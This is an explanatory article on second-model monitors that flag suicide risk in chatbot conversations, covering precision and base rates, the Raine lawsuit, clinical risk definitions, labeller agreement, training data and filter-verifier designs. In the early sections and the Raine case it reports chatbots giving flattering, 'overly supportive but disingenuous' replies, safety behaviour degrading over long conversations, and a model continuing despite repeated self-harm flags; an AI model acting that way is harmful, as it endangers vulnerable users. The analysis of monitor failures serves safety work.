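# Detecting suicide risk in chatbot conversations with a second monitoring model: design, false alarms and user friction

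## What a second monitoring model is and why chatbots use one

Many companies that run chatbots also run a second AI model that reads the conversations for signs that a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. The user never talks to this second model and often doesn't know it exists. When it finds such signs, the system may, for example, show a helpline number or pass the conversation to a member of staff. Email spam filters work in much the same way, but errors are more serious here. A miss can mean that someone in danger gets no help, and a false alarm affects someone who may only have been writing a crime novel or complaining about an exam.

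### From message to response

When a student types "I can't do this anymore" to a chatbot, the language model that talks with the user, called the main model, writes a reply. The message and the reply are each one turn. A copy of the message also goes to a second model, the monitor, which writes nothing to the student. It usually outputs only a score, a number representing how likely the text is to show risk. Engineers set a threshold in advance, and a score above it counts as a flag. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a score of 0.62 is a flag. A flag triggers whatever response the company has built, such as a helpline banner, a safer reply or human review.

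How well the monitor works depends a good deal on what it reads. Nobody could tell from those five words alone whether the user was upset about a chemistry exam or in crisis, but the forty turns before them would often make it clear. Some monitors also read the main model's replies, since those can be harmful too.

If the system holds each reply until the monitor finishes, it can replace a bad one, but every user waits a little longer for every message. A monitor that runs alongside the main model adds no delay, but the user may read a bad reply before the flag arrives. A system can also use more than one threshold. For example, a middling score might bring up a banner, and a very high score might send the conversation to a human reader.

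A score of 0.62 is the monitor's estimate of the probability that the text belongs to a category people defined beforehand, not the probability that the student will attempt suicide. The estimate may be badly calibrated, so the share of messages scoring 0.62 that really belong in the category could be well above or below 62%.

### Why developers do not rely on the main model alone

Current main models can recognise a suicidal message, and developers train them to answer with care. A monitor uses computing power on every turn, so it needs some justification.

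Chatbots use a second model partly because of how developers train the main one. Developers rely heavily on people's ratings of its replies, and people tend to like replies that are warm and take their side. The model therefore leans towards agreement, which is dangerous when a user has written that life is pointless. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has conceded that its GPT-4o model at one point "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission appears in the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the law firm representing the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Users don't rate a monitor's output for warmth, so its training doesn't include this pressure to agree.

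Long conversations are the other weak spot. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Edelson PC cites related figures from the GPT-5 system card, the safety report OpenAI published with that model. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% of the time in tests with several rounds of conversation. The tests differ, so length may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is consistent with OpenAI's description. A monitor that scores each turn separately is less affected by this kind of drift, a gradual shift over many turns towards greater risk or towards encouragement by the main model, but it loses the context of earlier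 turns.

A separate monitor is also convenient for engineers, an advantage that is probably underrated. They can run it over thousands of stored conversations that clinicians have already labelled and count its mistakes. If it raises too many false alarms, they can adjust its threshold without changing how the chatbot explains algebra or writes code. Retraining the main model to be more sensitive to suicide risk is less targeted. It might also make the model's replies too cautious when users ask for murder mysteries, and the company would have to test everything again to find out. The monitor can stay in place when the company replaces its main model, though someone should check that it still works on the new model's style of reply.

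A monitor adds a second layer of protection on top of the main model's own training, but it is not necessarily better at recognizing suicide risk. It is often smaller than the main model, and two models trained on similar text may well miss the same things.

### Measuring hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 conversations, of which 100 show real risk. It flags 90 of those and mistakenly flags 200 of the safe ones.

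| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe conversations | 200 | 9,700 | 9,900 |
| Total | 290 | 9,710 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of risky cases that the monitor flags (here 90 of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags (200 of 9,900, or about 2%). Specificity is the share of safe cases that it correctly leaves unflagged (about 98%). Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct (90 of 290, or 31%).

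So more than two-thirds of the monitor's flags are false alarms, even though it wrongly flags only one safe conversation in fifty. This happens because safe conversations outnumber risky ones by 99 to 1, and 2% of the larger group is more conversations than 90% of the smaller one. The result depends mainly on the base rate, which is the share of all monitored conversations that are risky. The table uses a base rate of 1%, but suicidal conversations are rarer than that in ordinary chatbot traffic, so precision there is even lower.

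Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor gets right, is misleading when few conversations involve someone at risk. The monitor in the table is right about 9,790 of 10,000 conversations, or 97.9%. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 99% while missing every person at risk. Edelson PC cites OpenAI documentation that puts the self-harm accuracy of its Moderation API, a tool that scores text and images for harmful content, at up to 99.8%. Without the base rate and the rates of missed cases and false alarms, readers can tell little from that figure about how many people in danger the tool would catch.

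The 200 mistaken flags also cause friction for users, which means anything a safeguard adds that interrupts, delays or changes the conversation. Examples include a banner, or a reply that turns stiff and cautious halfway through a short story. People whom the monitor flags correctly experience friction too, and for some of them an abrupt change of tone may make things worse.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. Over the following months, he began writing to it about his anxiety and then about suicide. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They want damages and court-ordered changes to the product, including age verification and parental controls (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI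 Over Teen's Suicide*).

The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image Adam sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Of those, 181 scored over 50% confidence and 23 scored over 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. If the figures are right, the choice of threshold was hardly the obstacle to intervening, since counting only scores over 90% would still have left 23 messages to act on.

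The main model also seems to have detected the danger. According to Edelson PC, Adam asked ChatGPT in March 2025 whether it would consider him suicidal, and it answered that he was describing suicidal ideation. The term covers thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent.

According to the family, these flags led to very little action. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, although ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce the text of a copyrighted book. The lawyers say ChatGPT did respond to his explicit statements of intent by gently suggesting that he reach out for help, but then continued the conversation.

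Until May 2024, according to Edelson PC, OpenAI's guidelines required the model to refuse when users raised self-harm. The firm says new guidelines that month required it to give these users room to feel heard, and not to change the subject or end the conversation. Edelson attributes the change to OpenAI's desire for engagement. A more charitable explanation is that a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. But a model that stays in the conversation needs a way to escalate as evidence of risk accumulates, and the Raines allege that the three-hundredth flag in OpenAI's system had no more effect than the first.

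The detector also failed in this case. According to Edelson PC, it gave the last photograph Adam uploaded, on the morning he died, a 0% score for self-harm risk, apparently because it scored the image without the months of earlier messages that would have made its meaning plain. The lawyers argue that OpenAI had the technology to analyse whole conversations and that this would have revealed the pattern, but they don't show that anyone ran such an analysis at the time.

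The other difficulty is hindsight, because 377 flags look unmistakable to a reader who knows the outcome. The lawsuit gives no count of accounts with similar records whose owners were never in danger, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how precise an alarm based on repeated flags would have been. It could have been very precise, or it could have produced many false alarms, for example on people writing horror fiction.

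In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and said that a full reading of the chat history shows it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that went back several years before he first used it. Much of this can be true alongside the family's account. Both sides agree that ChatGPT suggested help, but they disagree about whether doing so repeatedly was an adequate response and about what caused the death.

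No jury has weighed any of this, and the case was still pending at the start of December 2026. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined it with eleven other lawsuits over ChatGPT, against the Raines' wishes and with OpenAI's support, and put them all on hold until a trial judge was assigned. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). One open question is whether ChatGPT counts as a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules of product liability.

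Lawsuits against OpenAI are increasing. The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet, counted 33 joined cases by 1 December in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October. The attorneys general accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and Florida had sued on similar grounds in June.

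### What a flag sets off

Perhaps OpenAI should have tied its flags to a stronger response, but a stronger response reaches everyone the monitor flags. Of the 290 flagged conversations in the table, 90 involve people at risk and 200 do not. If the response is a helpline banner, the 90 see a number they might call, and the other 200 scroll past a line they didn't need. If the response is a message to a parent, 90 families may get a warning in time, but up to 200 others get a frightening message about a teenager who was writing a story or venting about school. Some of those teenagers may stop confiding in anyone.

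A good detector is useless without a good response, as the Raines' allegations illustrate. Every response also has a downside when the detector is wrong, so the two have to suit each other. A monitor with 31% precision may be good enough for showing a banner but not nearly good enough for calling the police.

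## Defining which messages count as suicide risk

The number of false alarms depends on which messages a company defines as suicide risk. Suppose a monitor flags 100 conversations. In 30 of them the user is thinking about suicide, in 45 the user is writing fiction about it, and in 25 the user is complaining that a deadline is "killing" them. If the company wants to flag only users at risk, 70 of these are false alarms. If it also wants to flag fiction about suicide, the same model at the same threshold produces 25.

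In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a safety system at Sword Health, a digital health company, on simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled. They first counted a conversation as risky if even one psychologist saw risk in it, then recalculated the results using a majority vote. Precision for threats against other people fell from 84% to 55%, although the system's flags were the same. The results for self-harm barely changed, so the labelling rule doesn't always matter this much, but developers have to try both rules to find out.

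### The topic, the user and the reply

"Detecting suicide risk" can mean finding text about suicide, finding users who are at risk now, or finding chatbot replies that encourage self-harm. Each needs its own labels.

Text about suicide is the easiest to find. A list of words finds much of it, but also catches history essays, news stories and questions from people who work in prevention. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *MindGuard* that general-purpose safety filters mostly work at this level. These filters may treat a remark about someone else's self-harm, or about self-harm years ago, as a current crisis, and they can miss early or indirect signs of a real one. Chatbots have made the same mistake in their own replies. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe a 2025 study by the research organisation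 RAND in which Google's Gemini did not answer directly when asked how many people in the United States die by suicide each year.

A user's present risk is harder to judge than whether a message mentions suicide, because it depends on who is speaking, about whom, and when. The word "suicide" can be absent from the messages of someone in danger and appear many times in someone else's sociology dissertation.

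Harmful chatbot replies are separate from suicide risk in the user's messages. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, developers can use the suicide category in Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to block responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. A user who writes "I want to die" and gets a kind, sensible answer is at risk, but the reply is fine. A cheerful user might ask a chatbot to play a cruel character and be told that the world would be better off without them. That reply is harmful even though the user has shown no risk. With a single "self-harm" score, operators can't tell which of these has happened, and the two call for different responses.

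### How clinicians grade risk

Clinicians treat suicide risk as a matter of degree. Many use the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Posner, Brent and colleagues, 2009), which divides suicidal ideation into five levels.

| Level | What the person reports |
|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | Wishing to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up |
| 2. Non-specific active thoughts | Thoughts of killing oneself, without a method, intent or plan |
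| 3. Active ideation with a method | Thoughts about how, but no intention of acting on them |
| 4. Active ideation with some intent | Some intention of acting, but no specific plan |
| 5. Active ideation with plan and intent | A plan at least partly worked out, and some intention of carrying it out |

The first level is passive ideation, and the other four are active. Posner and colleagues record behaviour separately from thoughts. Their behaviour category covers actual attempts, attempts interrupted by someone or something else, attempts the person broke off, and preparations such as writing a note or giving away valued possessions. They have a separate category for non-suicidal self-injury, which is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. An act of self-injury counts as a suicide attempt if the person wished to die even a little.

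Clinics often convert the answers into broader risk levels. In *Piloting a Peer Support Program for Patients Who Screen Positive*, for example, patients counted as moderate risk if they had thought about a method or had shown suicidal behaviour more than three months earlier. They counted as high risk if they had some intent, a plan, or suicidal behaviour within the past three months.

A monitor can't copy this scale directly, because the scale is an interview. A trained person asks whether the patient has thoughts of suicide, then whether they have thought about how, then whether they intend to act. A monitor has only what the user chose to type. "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up" is level 1 when read alone, but the person who wrote it could be at level 5 and not have said so. People also move between levels, sometimes within one conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz report that clinicians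 debate whether anyone should label people by risk level at all.

Still, a developer has to choose a threshold, and a threshold at level 1 includes many more people than one at level 4. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two estimates that differ in definition as well as unit. The estimate for users covers explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the estimate for messages covers explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

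### A narrow definition and a broad one

The codebook in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best starting point for a definition that developers could give to labellers. It was written to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A user's message counts as suicidal if it explicitly expresses a present or future intention, desire or plan to die by suicide or to do serious physical harm to oneself. Mentions of access to means, or signs that an act is imminent, also count.

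The exclusions do much of the work:

- metaphors, such as "I died laughing"
- intentions that lie in the past
- self-harm by anyone other than the user
- violence towards others
- drug and alcohol abuse, unless the message explicitly links it to suicide or self-harm
- text that isn't part of the exchange between user and chatbot, such as a pasted document written for someone else.

Moore and colleagues had a language model apply these rules, giving it the three preceding messages for context and asking for a score from 0 to 10. Two of the researchers checked the 81 messages that scored 9 or more and confirmed 69 of them, or 85%. That is good precision for such a rare category, but they checked only the messages the model had picked out, so the figure doesn't measure how many it missed.

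Even this definition leaves room for interpretation. The rules require an explicit statement, but one of the confirmed messages reads "I don't want to be here anymore. I feel too sad", which could come from someone who only wants to leave a party. Readers probably recognised a familiar way of talking about death, but a strict labeller could have rejected the message.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a much broader definition. Its classifier flags potential suicidal ideation and also fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm, so a novelist can trigger it even when it works as intended. Anthropic doesn't explain why it included fiction, but the choice is easy to defend. Some people find it easier to write about a character than about themselves, and the two can look identical from the text alone. In its separate tests of Claude's replies, Anthropic groups fiction with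 research questions and indirect expressions of distress as cases where the user's intent is unclear. The classifier only brings up a banner with sources of help, so a mistake is only a minor inconvenience to the novelist.

### Six messages that resemble risk

Look-alikes are messages that share words or themes with a suicidal message, although the user may be in no danger. The table applies three definitions of suicide risk to six look-alikes. The third column uses categories that Farinhas and colleagues developed with psychologists for mental health chatbots. These categories count indirect suicidal ideation as risk but metaphor and past trauma as safe. Much of the last column is inference because Anthropic's public description is short.

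| Message | Moore and colleagues | Farinhas and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom: "This exam is killing me" | No | No | Probably not |
| Pasted song lyric about suicide | No | Not addressed | Probably |
| Scene from a novel in which a character plans suicide | No | Not addressed | Yes |
| Bereavement: "My brother killed himself last year" | No | No | Probably not |
| Worry about a friend: "She says she wants to die" | No | Probably not | Probably |
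| Past attempt: "I tried to kill myself in 2019" | No | Only if linked to current thoughts | Unclear |

Idioms that mention suicide or death are easy to rule out, and a monitor that flags them needs more work. Song lyrics are harder to classify. Moore and colleagues give a lyric about suicide as their example of what not to label, but a teenager who pastes the same verse every night without comment may be expressing suicidal thoughts.

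A single sentence can change the category of a message about bereavement. If the user adds "I just want to be with him again", Farinhas and colleagues would probably count that as indirect ideation, while labellers using the narrower codebook would have to decide whether it is explicit enough. The user might also be expressing only a religious hope.

When a user worries that a friend may be suicidal, flagging the message can be useful even though the user is safe, because a helpline that advises friends and relatives could help the user. But an alert saying that the user is suicidal would be false and possibly damaging. Developers could give these messages their own label instead of forcing them into "safe" or "at risk".

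A past attempt is the most awkward thing to exclude. Saltz and Leibowicz call past behaviour the strongest predictor of suicide, and the clinic described above would rate this user as being at moderate risk because of an attempt years ago. But many people mention an old attempt while talking about their recovery, and showing them a crisis message each time would teach them to stop mentioning it. A sensible compromise might be to not flag the disclosure by itself, but to let it affect how the monitor classifies later ambiguous messages.

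A definition also needs a rule for messages that are too unclear to classify. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that checks a chatbot's replies against rules set by two clinicians. If the system can't determine whether a message shows a crisis, it treats the message as if it does. After the team revised the specification, with the same language model, the share of replies that the guardrail blocked on 500 borderline prompts rose from 6% to 16%. Most of these prompts were presumably harmless, because a majority of the safety models used to select them had classified each one as not harmful.

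Of the 50 extra blocks, a net 6 came from changes to the clinicians' rules, and the rest came from rewording the questions that the language model answers about each conversation. So two teams can agree on a definition and still get quite different numbers of false alarms because they phrase it differently in the model's instructions.

### How far experts agree

Farinhas and colleagues asked three licensed psychologists to label 1,134 user turns from 67 conversations in which other psychologists had played patients. All three gave the same label to 94.4% of the turns, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

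Both figures are right. A majority of labellers marked just 3.7% of the turns unsafe, so labellers who marked nearly everything safe without reading it would agree most of the time. For example, two clinicians might each read 100 messages from a set where risk is rare and 100 from a set where it is common.

| | Risk is rare | Risk is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both see risk | 2 | 48 |
| Only one sees risk | 4 | 4 |
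| Neither sees risk | 94 | 48 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.3% | 50% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.48 | 0.92 |

The last row is Cohen's kappa, a close relative of alpha. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In the first column that is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. The clinicians agree that 94 messages show no risk, but of the six where at least one of them sees risk, they agree on only two.

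The same effect appears in real data. Moore and colleagues tested agreement on suicidal messages with a sample of 20, half of which their model had already marked as positive. Three raters were unanimous on 90% of the messages, a lower share than the psychologists agreed on, yet their kappa was 0.86. Kappa was only 0.48 for chatbot replies that encourage or enable self-harm, which suggests that people find it harder to judge the chatbot's words than the user's.

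Areias and colleagues found that experts agreed more on whether a conversation was risky than on where the risk started. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for single turns. When more than one psychologist identified a conversation as unsafe, they picked the same starting turn in 61% of cases and were more than one turn apart in 25%. Part of the gap may come from the mix of cases, since about three-quarters of the conversations were risky. The choice of statistic also matters. Agreement on single turns was 0.88 when measured by Gwet's AC1, which penalises rare categories less than alpha does.

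Agreement was lower still, at 0.43, on whether the chatbot had responded at the right level. OpenAI reports a similar result for its clinicians, who agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They were judging the chatbot rather than the user's risk. If roughly half the replies were desirable, that would be a chance-corrected figure of about 0.42 to 0.54. Two clinical psychology trainees working with Lyu and colleagues gave the same severity grade to only 63% of messages, though they were within one grade of each other on 89 of the 94.

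Disagreement like this limits how accurate anyone can show a monitor to be. In the earlier example where risk is rare, if the first clinician's labels are treated as the truth, the second clinician has a sensitivity and a precision of 50%. A monitor that scored 95% on the same test would mostly have learned to match the first clinician's labelling habits. Taking a majority vote among more labellers helps, but it also hides cases where a minority correctly identified a risk. It would be better for developers to publish how often their experts disagreed and to report results separately for the messages they disagreed on.

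### Expressed risk and future attempts

All these definitions concern what a user expresses now. Predicting who will later attempt suicide is a different task, and evidence suggests it is hard to do accurately.

McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people. Of those who later died by suicide, only 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. Of those who had expressed such thoughts, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of about nine years, and outside psychiatric settings the figure was 0.3%. So even a monitor that detected every suicidal statement without error would probably predict deaths poorly. The comparison is loose, since a clinician may ask someone once and a person may message a chatbot daily, but a better language model still couldn't detect thoughts that people never express.

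Machine learning hasn't solved the problem either. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that mostly used health records to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. The 82% came from case-control studies, which select people by whether they had the outcome and tend to overstate accuracy. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a similar sensitivity of 51% and specificity of 96% for non-suicidal self-injury.

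Precision was also low, at 6% for suicide and 16% to 17% for self-harm. Spittal and colleagues calculate that it would be about 0.1% in the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. They judge the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than older questionnaires. Only three of the 53 underlying studies had a low risk of bias.

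Detecting suicidal messages is still useful. A user who writes that they want to die needs help at that moment, so flagging the message is not a false alarm even if they are still alive ten years later. But a company shouldn't present its monitor's score as a forecast, or use a low score to decide that someone needs no support. For patients who come to hospital after self-harm, Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing everyone's needs and offering care on that basis, without first sorting them into high and low risk.

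## Building the detector

To build a monitor, developers need conversations in which people express suicidal thoughts, and many more in which they don't. Real conversations are private and hard to obtain, so some developers use language models to write artificial ones. Both kinds of data leave out some of what a chatbot monitor will have to handle.

### Real and artificial conversations

krisenchat is a German crisis service that counsels people up to the age of 25 by text message. Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, trained a classifier on its transcripts. They began with 14,073 sessions and ended up with 1,348, partly because they left out users under 14 and sessions too short to judge. Three trained raters graded each session on the Columbia scale and settled disagreements by discussion. The team then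 merged the grades into three classes: no suicidal thoughts, suicidal ideation without a method, and a more advanced class that covers methods, intent and attempts.

In one design, a pretrained language model turns each message into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A smaller network processes these lists in order and outputs a probability for each class. The classifier misclassified only about 1% of suicidal sessions as non-suicidal. It was much worse at distinguishing severity, correctly identifying 65% of the sessions with ideation and 72% of the advanced ones. An older method, which represents words without their context, identified only 28% of the advanced sessions, so pretraining on ordinary text seems to help a lot when there are few examples.

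These results probably overstate the classifier's performance. The team had removed sessions with severe self-harm from the non-suicidal group, which excluded some of the hardest cases. They also duplicated sessions from the rarer classes in the test set, so the precision figures wouldn't carry over to a service with a different mix of users. The classifier's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, and Thomas and colleagues advise correcting them before any clinical use.

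A more basic limitation of crisis-line data is that they differ from chatbot conversations. People who write to a crisis line are looking for help, and a counsellor may ask them directly about suicide, whereas a chatbot user may mention it once, between two questions about homework. Crisis-line transcripts also contain few of the murder mysteries and song lyrics that cause false alarms in chatbot conversations. Crisis-line users are also younger and more often female than the general public. *Text Psychometrics*, a study of 52,270 conversations from the American service Crisis Text Line, cites figures of 76% under the age of 25 and 79% female. A monitor trained on such data may be worse at recognising how a 55-year-old man writes about wanting to die.

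Artificial conversations avoid the privacy problem, and developers can generate as many examples of rare situations as they want, but those examples may be too clear. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter made by Verily, a health technology company that employs most of them. They had language models write 1,800 messages. Half showed a crisis, such as suicide risk, psychosis or abuse, and 91% of those stated the danger outright. The other half covered topics like appointments, insurance and lab results. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on the labels (kappa 0.99), which suggests that the messages were easy to tell apart.

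The filter caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. Nelson and colleagues then tested it on 794 messages written by people, from an NVIDIA collection in which the safe messages also related to mental health. It caught 98.2% of the crisis messages in this set but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the safe ones. The filter may struggle to distinguish people in crisis from people who are sad but in no danger, even if it can tell "I want to die" from a question about insurance.

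Some developers combine the two kinds of data. Areias and colleagues built 200 patient profiles from real Reddit posts and had a language model play each patient. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, trained its classifier on real use of its own product. Such data most closely matches what the monitor will read, but a company can only collect it once it has users, so the first version has to be trained on other data.

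### How Sword Health built MindGuard

Farinhas and colleagues trained MindGuard, Sword Health's family of classifiers, entirely on artificial dialogues. They wrote about 300 scenarios with help from clinical experts. Each scenario describes a patient's symptoms, mood and writing style, and how the risk should develop. The risk may rise slowly, stay ambiguous or fade.

One language model then plays the patient, following the scenario, while another plays a therapist who hasn't seen it. Afterwards a judge model labels each patient message as safe, self-harm risk or risk of harm to others. It does this five times, and the majority label is used. This produced 5,812 labelled turns, of which 21.3% showed self-harm risk and 16.5% showed risk to others. Those shares are far higher than in ordinary chatbot traffic, so developers who use such a classifier elsewhere would need to recalibrate its scores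 before reading them as probabilities.

The judge sees the whole conversation, including what the patient says later. This improves the labels, because a vague remark in the fourth turn may become clear by the ninth. But the classifier has to decide at the fourth turn, so its training partly rewards guessing what comes next. Another weakness is that the same model, GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai, played the patients and judged their messages. If GLM-4.6 can't reproduce or recognize how some people express despair, that way of speaking will be missing from both the dialogues and the labels. Taking five votes from one model evens out random errors but can't fix errors that all five share.

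Farinhas and colleagues built the classifier from Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose safety model. They fine-tuned two versions, meaning they trained them further on the new examples. One has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the other 8 billion, both small by current standards. At each turn, the classifier receives the user's new message and the conversation so far, and its score is the probability it gives to the word "unsafe". The training examples were at most 4,096 tokens long, or roughly 3,000 English words, and a conversation that lasts all evening may well be longer.

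The test used the 1,134 psychologist-labelled turns described in the previous section. For each classifier, the team found the threshold that caught 90% or 95% of the risky turns and counted how many safe turns it flagged. The comparison models were versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy supplied by the developer.

| Classifier | False positive rate at 90% sensitivity | False positive rate at 95% sensitivity |
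|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82.2% | 93.1% |

At 95% sensitivity, the larger MindGuard model, which was trained for this task, wrongly flagged about 59 of the 1,092 safe turns. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged about 96, and the largest gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged about 145 despite having 15 times as many parameters as the MindGuard model.

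The size of the difference is uncertain because only about 42 of the test turns were risky, and only about 20 of those concerned self-harm. Catching 95% of the risky turns means catching 40 of the 42, so the threshold depends on the risky turn with the third-lowest score. Relabelling that one turn could change every figure in the last column. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, catching 40 of 42 would be compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 84% to 99%.

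MindGuard also had advantages in this test. It had learned Sword Health's risk categories from thousands of examples, while the other models received them only in a prompt. The therapist was a proprietary model in both the test conversations and MindGuard's training dialogues. Sword Health sells mental-health services and has a commercial interest in the result, but it has released the models, test data and risk categories, so anyone can repeat the comparison or try the classifiers on other conversations.

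Farinhas and colleagues also tested what MindGuard adds to a working chatbot. They wrote 145 scripts in which a simulated patient starts with everyday stress and brings up a crisis at a set point, and ran each one five times. When the classifier flagged a message, the system sent the main model an instruction to deal with the danger. With GLM-4.6 as the main model and no classifier, the chatbot carried on with ordinary therapy in 25.1% of the runs. Adding the 4B version of MindGuard reduced this to 7.6%, compared with about 14% for the largest gpt-oss-safeguard model. Replies that encouraged or assisted something dangerous fell from 13.7% to 3.3%.

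The improvement is large, but more than half of the scripts concerned danger to other people, so the figures are not for suicide risk alone. GLM-4.6 also judged the outcomes, including those of its own replies. The scripted crises appear at a planned point and in explicit words, which probably makes them easier to detect than most real ones. Farinhas and colleagues call the test an illustration rather than a full measure of safety.

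### A fast filter and a slower verifier

A single classifier has to trade missed cases against false alarms. A common way to ease this trade-off is to have a fast classifier flag even doubtful cases, then have a slower, more thorough model (the verifier) recheck the flagged ones.

According to Stamatis and colleagues, Ash first screens messages with a filter that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Slingshot AI tuned this filter for sensitivity, and a language model then checks the flagged messages with an emphasis on precision. If this model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. The system also checks Ash's replies more closely for up to five more turns or until the session ends. The main model is not involved in triggering the banner, so a user who mentions a suicide attempt from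 years ago may see it while Ash continues the conversation.

The benefit is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the filter catches 98% of risky messages and the verifier 95%, and that each wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The system acts only when both flag a message. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

- combined sensitivity: 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93
- combined false positive rate: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

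Of 10,000 safe messages, the filter alone would flag 500, and the two together only 25. But more people at risk would go unnoticed, because the combination misses 69 of every 1,000 risky messages, compared with 20 for the filter alone.

In practice the two stages' errors aren't independent. If the filter wrongly flags a song lyric about suicide, the verifier is likely to flag it too, since both respond to the same words. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 safe messages resemble risky ones in this way, and each stage wrongly flags 40% of those and about 1% of the rest. Each stage still wrongly flags 5% of safe messages overall.

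| Safe messages | Number | Flagged by the filter | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 1,000 | 400 | 160 |
| Everyday messages | 9,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 161 |

The combined false positive rate is now 1.6% instead of 0.25%, more than six times as high, although neither stage has become worse. The verifier still removes two-thirds of the false alarms, but that is far below the 95% expected from multiplying the two stages' false positive rates.

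Shared errors affect sensitivity much less than they affect false alarms. If one stage catches 98% of risky messages and the other 95%, the combination catches at most 95%, and at least 93% even if the two never miss the same message. A developer can therefore estimate the extra misses fairly well by testing each stage separately, but has to run both on the same safe messages to find out how many false alarms remain. Giving the verifier something the filter lacks, such as a longer stretch of the conversation or a model from a different family, should also help.

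Areias and colleagues published a two-stage successor to MindGuard in July 2026. A similar small classifier reads each message in context, and a reasoning model, which they call a pass-gate, rechecks the messages it flags. On messages from the NVIDIA collection, the system had a sensitivity of 88% and a false positive rate of 2%. Verily's filter, whose second stage only sorts crises by type and doesn't recheck flags, had a sensitivity of 98.2% and a false positive rate of 14.1% on messages from the same collection. The comparison is rough because the two teams chose different subsets and labelled them differently, but the arithmetic does predict that rechecking flags would lower both rates.

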